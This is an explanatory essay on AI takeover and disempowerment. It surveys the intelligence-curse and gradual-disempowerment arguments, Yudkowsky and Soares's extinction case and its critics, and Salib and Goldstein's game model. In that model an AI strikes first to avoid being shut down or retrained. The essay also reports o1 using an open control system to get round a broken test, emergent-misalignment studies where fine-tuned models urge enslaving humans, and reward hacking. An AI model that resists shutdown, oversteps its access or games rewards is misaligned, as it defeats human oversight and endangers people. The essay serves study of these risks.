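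When labour is plentiful, owning people is less profitable than hiring them. Suppose that a free worker produces 100 a year and costs 60 in wages, while a slave produces 80 and costs 30 to keep. The owner makes 40 from the free worker and 50 from the slave, so he keeps slaves even though the country would produce more without slavery. Now suppose that the population grows until free workers will accept 35, and nothing else changes. The owner makes 65 from a free worker and still only 50 from a slave, so he frees his slaves and hires them back. In Domar's phrase, they become free "provided they stay poor", because the owner gains from freeing them only while wages are low.

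England after the Black Death fits this theory poorly. The plague made labour scarce from 1348, which should have strengthened serfdom, but serfdom declined. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* gives a common explanation, that peasants could now leave for vacant holdings elsewhere. Domar admits that he has no good economic explanation. He suggests that landowners who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other landowners, so landowners could not unite behind a ban on movement.

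*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, combines the two effects in one model. An employer can spend money on force, which makes refusing the job more painful for the worker. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, so employers gain more by forcing them to work harder. But scarcity can also improve what workers could get by going elsewhere, which makes coercion less worthwhile. The result depends on which effect is larger.

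Abundant AI labour would worsen people's outside options, which would make them easier to coerce, but it would also make their output worth less. Once that output was worth less than the cost of feeding and guarding them, no employer would gain by forcing them to work. In Domar's crowded country, freed slaves could at least sell their labour for enough to live on, because their only competitors also had to eat. People competing with machines would not have that assurance.

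### Rulers who live on oil

A ruler may depend on his people even if employers do not, because he needs taxes and soldiers. The best evidence about rulers who don't need taxes comes from countries with valuable resources. The idea that such wealth can do harm is old. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* quotes Ricardo, who remarked in 1817 that Spain and Portugal, which owned the gold and silver mines, were perhaps the most beggarly countries in Europe after Poland. Scholars of the Middle East revived the subject in the 1970s with the concept of the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource rather than on taxes from its citizens.

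Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this to AI. They argue that states build schools, roads and courts largely because productive citizens pay more tax, and that firms treat employees well because they need them. A rentier state gets its money from resources such as oil, so its rulers invest in getting those resources to port and have less reason to invest in people. AI that could do all work would put every government in this position. Firms would stop hiring junior staff, then lay off more senior ones as the systems improved, and the state would come to rely on taxes from AI companies. People would have no wages to tax and no labour to withhold, so they would have little power to demand a share of the wealth.

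Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people in their armies and ministries. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. According to Butterick, income taxes made up 48% of US government revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes another 36%.

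Oil does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same autocrat since then. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

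Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat, as most of the Gulf monarchs did, bought their people off with welfare. If this is correct, Omanis did not have to be useful as workers to get hospitals, because their ruler had reason to fear that they would revolt.

Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who pays people off can always go back to repressing them, and that AI would make repression easier. With automated surveillance and cheap armed drones, a government could find nearly every plot and defeat any uprising. This is probably the most important difference between oil and AI, because a sultan with oil still relies on soldiers who have relatives among the people he might order them to shoot.

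### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and to institutions in general. Large institutions today give people roughly what they want, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to serve people to some extent because they cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

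They describe several ways a state depends on its people. A government that wants tax revenue needs skilled workers, so it pays for schools. It recruits its police and soldiers from the population, so it cannot mistreat people too badly, and a soldier may refuse to fire. Officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply the law. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police. Each time AI takes over one of these jobs, the government has one less reason to consider what people want.

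People can lose influence without anyone planning it. A country that insisted on human soldiers and officials could fall behind rivals that did not, and a firm that kept human managers could lose to one that used AI to make decisions faster. The loss also spreads from business to politics, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying against limits.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer while deciding less and less, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance that humanity dies out through a gradual handover of this sort at 50%, with most of the risk in the 2030s. That number is a personal judgment, but the mechanism is the same one that threatened the cook.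 If the handover left AI systems in control, it would be an AI takeover even though no AI had attacked anyone.

One remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then have to rely entirely on the government staying honest. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative, but if they live on its payments instead, it has leverage over them.

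Butterick expects that AI companies would provide much of the support, as employers did in the company towns of the late nineteenth century. He accepts for the sake of argument that people would live well on these "goodies". But somebody who insults the American government still gets an unemployment cheque, because the constitution protects free speech, whereas a company could cut off anyone it chose. Workers who won better conditions in the past could both vote and strike. Butterick doubts that people without jobs would stand up to the companies that supported them.

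Butterick illustrates his fear for democracy with an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. A mechanical tomato harvester developed in California in the 1950s was so expensive that only large growers could afford it. The machine worked as its designers intended, but the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. Butterick regards literal human extinction as a remote possibility.

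Grace draws a much closer connection to extinction. She starts from three premises: people will build AI that does everything better than they do, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. If all three are true, people will have only what the AI chooses to give them. She says that asking whether unemployment or extinction is the greater worry is like asking whether people wear seatbelts to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

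Grace allows that mass unemployment and extermination could each happen without the other. AI that cared about people might put them all out of work and look after them, and a very capable AI might kill everyone before unemployment became a problem. Her argument depends heavily on the third premise. If AI agents do what their owners tell them, unemployed people have lost power to other people, who may have families, consciences or voters to answer to. The Cherokees' case shows that this may not be enough, but it would leave more room for politics than AI systems with goals of their own would.

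### Norway, pensioners and voters

Norway is the usual counter-example to the resource curse, because its people have remained free as well as rich. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug 2005) describes how the state took a large part in producing the oil and set taxes that guaranteed it a large income. The state later put the surplus into a fund, which according to Butterick now holds more than $2 trillion.

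Drago and Laine accept the example of Norway but say it is hard to copy, because Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already very democratic did not. That is fairly encouraging for today's democracies. But there has not yet been a democracy that needed no work from its citizens. Even in Norway, oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, so the state still depends on other sources for most of its money, including taxes on Norwegians' wages.

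Some researchers doubt that the resource curse exists in any general form. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while industrialising with the help of resource revenues. Butterick uses Venezuela to show how a democracy can fail. Hugo Chávez spent oil money on social programmes and used the resulting popularity to end term limits and take control of the judges. But Smith and Waldner note that oil had arguably paid for the decades of democracy before him.

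A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* makes the related objection that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. This seems right, and Leopold's rule is one of the differences. Drago and Laine respond by citing the political scientist Terry Karl, who argues that a state's source of revenue shapes the institutions it develops. Another commenter thinks that people are much more likely to lose control through a coup, propaganda or lobbying than through economic weakness. The reply to this is stronger: coups and lobbying both become easier once most people have no economic role, so the two dangers are hard to separate.

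Governments also support many people who do not work. The United States pays Social Security benefits to about 70 million people, most of them retired, and no politician can safely ignore them. This is good evidence that people can do well without producing anything, as long as they vote and the government counts the votes. It is weaker evidence about a society in which nobody works. Today's pensioners live largely on payroll taxes from workers, who support the system partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Taxes on AI could easily replace the money if output grew as much as many economists expect, but there would be no workers with their own interest in keeping the system going.

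People might also resist this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. In their account every feedback loop makes matters worse, but historically people have organised, resisted new technologies and changed course. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of powerful AI to cause upheaval, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank.

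That is a fair criticism of the forecast, although an upheaval may not end well for the people who start it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that a government with an automated police force could predict and stop protests before they became effective. But no government has such a force when the changes begin. People could still strike, withhold taxes or use their votes against AI companies while the state and employers needed them. Butterick thinks that for now the companies need the public more than the public needs them.

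## The case that a superintelligence would kill without hatred

People can use strikes, taxes and votes against someone who needs workers, money or consent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence would need none of these from people. They write that if any company or government builds one with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. They expect the AI to kill people while pursuing other goals, without hating anybody.

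*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the argument. A training program adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. Training for success also produces something like a will to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "wants" something only in the sense that a chess program defends its queen because doing so helps to win games. But an AI may end up wanting something its makers did not intend, much as evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and those people now crave ice cream. A superintelligence would likewise have strange goals of its own, and humanity could not stop it from pursuing them.

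Kraus objects that no engineer was overseeing evolution, pausing it to run tests and make corrections. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, objects that the book hardly defends its assumption that a superintelligence must have long-term goals, when a company might build one that only answers questions very well. That machine would be safer, but the review concedes that companies are trying to build AI that acts on its own. Even if such an AI existed, had goals unrelated to people, and could win a war against them, it would still need some reason to do anything that kills them.

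### Side effects, rivals and raw materials

The AI's industry might make Earth unfit to live on. The Argument gives examples from the book, in which an AI might use the oxygen in the air for something other than breathing, or run machines that give off a lot of waste heat. The AI would gain nothing from the deaths themselves. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, doubt that extinction could happen without intent. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers pollution from very fast industrial growth one of the more plausible dangers. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Soares, he calls it much more important than anything the AI might do to the Sun.

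An AI might also kill people because they could threaten it. Soares points out that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor. He thinks that killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. This motive makes most sense for an AI that has only just taken control. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have almost nothing to fear from people. Another commenter adds that guarding every human being with several superintelligences would not take many more resources than feeding that person.

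A weaker AI would lack the resources for such guards, and killing people might be its surest way to win. But it is also more likely to need people to run its power stations. An AI's motive to kill people is therefore probably strongest when losing them would harm it most.

Finally, the AI might want the matter and energy that people use. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. The AI could collect that energy only once, but Soares thinks it would do so because the extra energy would help it send out probes sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands. It could use both the living world and richer sources elsewhere, provided that it got more energy from the living world than it spent collecting it. Christiano calls this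 gain a rounding error.

An AI could gain much more from the Sun. Engineers have imagined a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that would capture all its light. If an AI built one without leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, Earth would freeze.

### Workers, advisers and trading partners

*Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, gives two central reasons to expect that being useful would not save people: they are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

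*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the supplement, covers the first reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think that human workers would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment. They don't expect people to be useful as advisers either. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use AI to make a diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. Some people reply that a variety of viewpoints is always helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, if so, a superintelligence could design many AI minds that would differ from one another more than people do and use less energy.

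On trade, Soares compares people to cows in *But why would the AI kill us?* Farmers keep cows partly because nobody can yet take one apart and reassemble it into something more useful. He expects the number of cows to fall once laboratories can grow meat cheaply. Similarly, a sufficiently capable AI could turn the atoms in a human body into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment.

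These arguments imply that being useful would save people only if they were the best possible means to something the AI wants. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that anyone who expects this started from a pleasant outcome and then looked for reasons to believe in it. They are right to warn against wishful thinking. But farmers kept their horses until they bought tractors, even though a better machine had been physically possible all along. An AI that could design the ideal robot would still have to manufacture it, and until then human workers might be the best available.

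### The price of sunlight

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answers them with a calculation in the essay that also contains his remark about horses and hay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, about 150 billion metres, it has spread out over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth catches the part that falls on an area of πr², so its share is:

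πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

That is 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares it with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. You could not get $77 by selling him a biscuit either, even if he wanted one, because he can buy biscuits for less elsewhere.

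People could survive on far less than all of Earth's sunlight. As Yudkowsky notes, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which gives these prices:

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10^−10 | $77 |
| Enough energy to run 8 billion human bodies | 2 × 10^−15 | 0.04 cents |

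Even if growing food and keeping people warm took a thousand times as much energy as their bodies use, the second price would rise only to about 36 cents.

Yudkowsky claims only that Arnault spends money on what he wants, which can include giving it away, and that his wealth does nothing for purposes he does not care about. Even if Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before he had paid for three billion things, and far more things than that are possible. The calculation refutes optimists who expect an AI to spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. But it also implies that very little concern would be enough. An AI that gave people's survival a billionth of the weight it gave everything else would leave them their sunlight.

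The essay also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight, since one with an easily satisfied goal would not. Yudkowsky argues that companies would not be content with an easily satisfied AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that training on hard problems makes AI systems persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

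The example is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence of unlimited ambition, since o1 was trying to get only one piece of text. A chess program is also persistent, but it does nothing beyond trying to win its game. Yudkowsky's argument about companies is harder to answer, because even if most AI systems were easygoing, one that wasn't would still endanger people. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, and that an AI with a hundred desires would have reason to seek more energy if just one of them could always be satisfied a little better with more.

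### Trade or war

Matthew Barnett's model of wages predicts that people may eventually earn too little to live on, but he doubts that AI systems would rob or kill them. He points out that workers trade with billionaires every day and earn far more than $77. Some countries have almost no army, yet their neighbours do not invade them. Barnett thinks this is usually because war destroys things and a compromise leaves both sides with more, rather than because of kindness. AI systems will start out under existing laws and will be able to sign contracts, so they could get rich without overthrowing anybody.

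Barnett also expects AI systems to vary greatly in ability, because nobody will pay to run a highly capable AI on a simple task. There might then be no obvious line separating all the productive AIs from all the useless humans. An AI that helped to strip the least productive of their property would have to worry about being next. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that the book, despite its title, is not filled with evidence that everyone would die.

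Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* They ask the reader to imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human inhabitants to obey them. They argue that this arrangement would clearly collapse, though nobody can say when. They also doubt that an AI that robbed people would get a bad reputation among other AIs, just as people don't call a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs may also be able to make agreements that people cannot join, by inspecting each other's minds for dishonesty or by jointly building a new AI that they both trust. People could not tell whether the design for such an AI was honest or fraudulent.

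This answer is good if a superintelligence would be as far beyond people in ability as people are beyond mice. But Kraus thinks there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that developers might be able to prevent most of them from conspiring without perfect control over the agents' goals. On that view, people would have AI allies who could understand the contract.

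### A game with 1,667 rounds

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn the idea of peace through trade into a formal model. They assume an AI with goals somewhat different from its owner's, strong enough that a war against it would be dangerous but not so strong that it would be sure to win. A company has every reason to shut down or retrain such an AI, because a replacement that shared more of the company's goals would be worth more. The law lets it do so and would send the police to help. The AI therefore has a reason to disable people before they disable it. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining the AI as an attack, and give the results these values:

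| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If people keep the peace, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace too. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true of people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have gotten 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

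A law that only forbade people to delete an AI would not reliably help. It would work only if the AI got more than 1,000 from submitting and people still got more than 3,000 from making it work for them. Those shares add up to more than 4,000, so the law could work if a one-sided attack brings in 5,000 but not if it brings in 3,999. The AI would also have reason to expect people to repeal the law, since obeying it costs them money.

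Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights companies have to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But a court could enforce a deal in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. Suppose each such deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Peace is then the better choice for each side unless it expects the other to attack, in which case it should still attack first. The law would help by showing each side that the other meant to trade.

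Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those people became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could have replaced the other with machines.

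The result depends heavily on what the winner of a war can do with what it seizes. In the model, the winner gets 5,000 once, while the profits of trade keep growing. If the seized land and computers also brought in 4 a round, the winner would always stay ahead of a trader earning 3 a round. The cook's land was likewise worth more to the AI's owner than trade with the cook. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an online essay, makes the same point about a person who can produce a hundred cat videos a day. If the world lasted only one day, an AI would try to take the person's resources even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. The longer the world lasts, the worse the odds it would accept, unless it also expected to lose something by trying. Salib and Goldstein leave out what the winner could produce over a long future, which is why they conclude that such a future favours peace.

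Peace also depends on the players' patience. Salib and Goldstein write that if the players valued later deals less than earlier ones, peace would generally just take more rounds to become the better choice. But if each deal is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, all future deals together are worth only 3,000, and trade never reaches the 5,000. The game must also have no known end. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would plan to attack then, so each would want to strike a little earlier than the other. An AI that knew when its robots would be ready might reason this way.

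Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails once human labour has no value to AI systems, or once an AI can win while losing almost nothing. They think both are further off than most people assume. For instance, an AI short of energy might invent fusion reactors and then be short only of computing power, which people do not need. People could also threaten to destroy whatever the AI hoped to capture. But if an AI is already strong enough to ignore all this, they write, "We are dead either way." Yudkowsky and Soares have that kind of AI in mind, so the two sides disagree less about incentives than about whether it will take a long time to arrive.

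In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends three measures for such a period: paying AI systems for their work, creating institutions through which people can make credible contracts with them, and training them to be very averse to risk. A risk-averse AI might prefer a modest, certain income to a gamble on ruling the world.

### How little concern would be enough

An AI might have reasons other than trade to spare people. Christiano, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, rather than the 99% he hears from pessimists. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion, or even a trillion. Keeping Earth habitable would mainly delay the AI, perhaps by a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people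 spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that made it.

Others might also give an AI a reason to keep people alive. An AI spreading through space might meet aliens who were fond of creatures like us and would trade for any people it had kept. Christiano makes a stranger suggestion that requires no contact. People who had kept control of AI somewhere else could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would then have a small reason to behave kindly. Philosophers call this acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate.

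In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if a misaligned AI took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without their consent so that they approve of it.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
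| An AI that wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not killed everyone | 5% | About a quarter of people die on average, including any extinction |

Greenblatt's 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity comes from a chain of guesses. He thinks it 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and 20% likely that a slight motive would not be enough. That leaves a chance of about 70% that the AI would save people and about 30% that it would not. He lowers the 30% to 25% because some AIs would care more than slightly and others would be in no hurry to build. A slight motive might fail because the AI was impatient, was racing other AIs, or cared too little to get round to saving people. The AI might also save people but little else, for example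 by keeping everyone in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to 20%. The figures are best read as a list of what would have to go right for people to survive. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes accepts the list but puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%. In the commenter's view, engineers skilled enough to give an AI real concern for people would also have prevented the takeover.

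### What Yudkowsky and Soares reply

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, the supplement's answer to these hopes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could care about people in many ways, hardly any of them good for us. An AI that liked to preserve humanity might edit it first, just as people who love nature might remove its parasites. An AI that wanted to grant everyone's wishes might grant somebody's wish for the end of the world. Another might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict any of these outcomes. They think that an AI probably would not come to care about people at all, and that its other desires would distort that care if it did.

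Christiano finds this too pessimistic. He thinks someone who is trying to help will normally try something else on seeing that the other party hates the help. An AI would not need to understand human wishes perfectly to notice that people do not want to die. That seems right about death, but it is less reassuring about subtler harms, which people might accept one step at a time.

In the comments on his post, Soares concedes more than the book's title suggests. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved copy, which he does not count as survival. He finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He is not highly confident in ruling out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or an asteroid-sized computer, and says he has not thought much about it because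 losing the rest of the universe matters more to him. He says he meant the post only to show what a completely indifferent AI would do.

Another commenter objects that most people care much more about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so a 50% chance of death is very different to them from near-certainty. Greenblatt doubts that the difference should change what anyone does about AI, since a takeover would be a disaster either way. But it matters to whether a takeover would exploit people or eliminate them, because an AI that kept people alive out of slight concern for them would be doing neither. Those people would be more like today's riding horses, with no influence over how many of them there should be.

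### Speed, numbers and concern

If AI systems gain power slowly, they may need human labour and be at risk of losing a war for years, and the case for trade is strong during those years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone. Kraus thinks they have not shown that such a break will happen. People who reject an overnight leap may still expect a fast transition. One commenter on Soares's post predicts less than six months between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them.

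The number of AIs also affects whether people would survive. A single AI would have no rival to hurry it, so it could easily wait a month while it moved people to safety, but nobody could hold it to a promise. Several AIs might enforce the law against one another, but they might also fight, which Christiano considers the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A lead of a few days would add almost nothing to what the AIs eventually own in total, but it could determine which of them owns it. Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to say whether there would be one AI or many, and think that several might merge. The commenter who predicts a gap of six months also expects rival AIs to combine against people, as European powers profited from their colonies while constantly fighting each other.

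Whether an AI cares about people probably matters more than either of these, since even a trace of concern could outweigh everything it would gain by killing them. It is also the hardest to check in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI could behave well 95% of the time for many reasons that would not last once it had the power to remake the world, so they would take little comfort from a language model that refused to harm people in a test. By the same reasoning, a model's agreement to harm people would be weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want.

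## Experiments on language models that call for enslaving or killing people

Some language models have called for enslaving or killing humanity after researchers trained them to do something quite different. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for help with Python programming. Each answer contained code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and the assistant gave no warning. When the researchers asked the model about other things, some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions other answers that told users to electrocute themselves or argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated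 conversations.

Betley and colleagues measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions. One asks the model to make a single wish, and another asks how to make a quick buck. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fits human values and, separately, on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on values and above 50 on coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Calls to enslave or kill people made up only part of these answers, which also included dangerous advice and praise for Nazis.

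The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on examples where users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The effect seemed to depend on the apparent motive for writing the insecure code rather than on the code itself.

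### Villains in the training data

Training a model on bad advice about car maintenance makes it misaligned at least as effectively as training it on insecure code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car repair. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect.

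Wang and colleagues then analysed the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of about two million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and turned each one up or down. The feature with the strongest effect responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. Several other features with strong effects respond to sarcasm.

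This suggests that further training on bad advice strengthens a villainous character the model has already learned. A language model learns to continue every sort of text, including the speeches of villains. Strengthening such a character makes bad advice more likely, but it also brings out the character's other views, including what to do with humanity. In some of the experiments, the model received only a score for each answer, with no examples to copy, and still became broadly misaligned. Because a score carries very little information, Wang and colleagues think that training drew on something the model had already learned.

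In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Turning up a single feature made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text related to the features that caused misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, a kind of story of which *R.U.R.* is an early example.

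Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of an evil persona. Before any bad training, they measured how far a model's internal activity on a test question was from its average activity on the training examples. The greater the distance, the less evil the model's answer to that question after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They found no consistent relationship in models that they simply told to act evil. They also tried to correct a model trained on bad medical advice by removing an internal pattern linked to misalignment. Removing the model's own pattern cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the pattern they had found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

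That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all misaligned models share a single villain. It doesn't rule out a villain who appears only in some settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of one. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on the mixture. The models looked almost normal until they were told to fill in a template and return their answer as a Python string, which made the conversation resemble the insecure code examples.

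| Insecure code in the training data | Told to answer as a Python string? | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | No | Under 0.4% | Under 2.1% |
| 20% | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of safe recipes and poisonous fish recipes. One model gave harmless answers to someone bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. They also retested the educational examples from the original study, a control that had seemed not to cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after training on them, but the misalignment showed only when the test question also mentioned an educational purpose.

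### Attempts to repeat the result

*An Emergent Mirage*, by Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), is the most sceptical of the follow-ups. They trained one Alibaba model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the misalignment returned in the second round, and most of the apparent quick correction disappeared. Some internal signs of misalignment that earlier researchers had reported also did not match the model's behaviour.

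Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, so their results mainly cast doubt on the proposed cures and explanations for it. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o, but Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, a model was still misaligned when the question contained hints of code.

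In the broadest check, Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and tested them with 3,202 prompts. They scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception and hostility to humans. Models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed, which is good evidence that the effect is real. But two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers could behave badly in very different ways, and that rate also depends on which questions are asked and which model marks the answers. One can therefore infer very little from the overall rate about how often a model calls for killing people.

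### Learning to cheat

Most AI companies have no reason to train a model on insecure code deliberately, but they do use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Sometimes a model can get a high score without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking.

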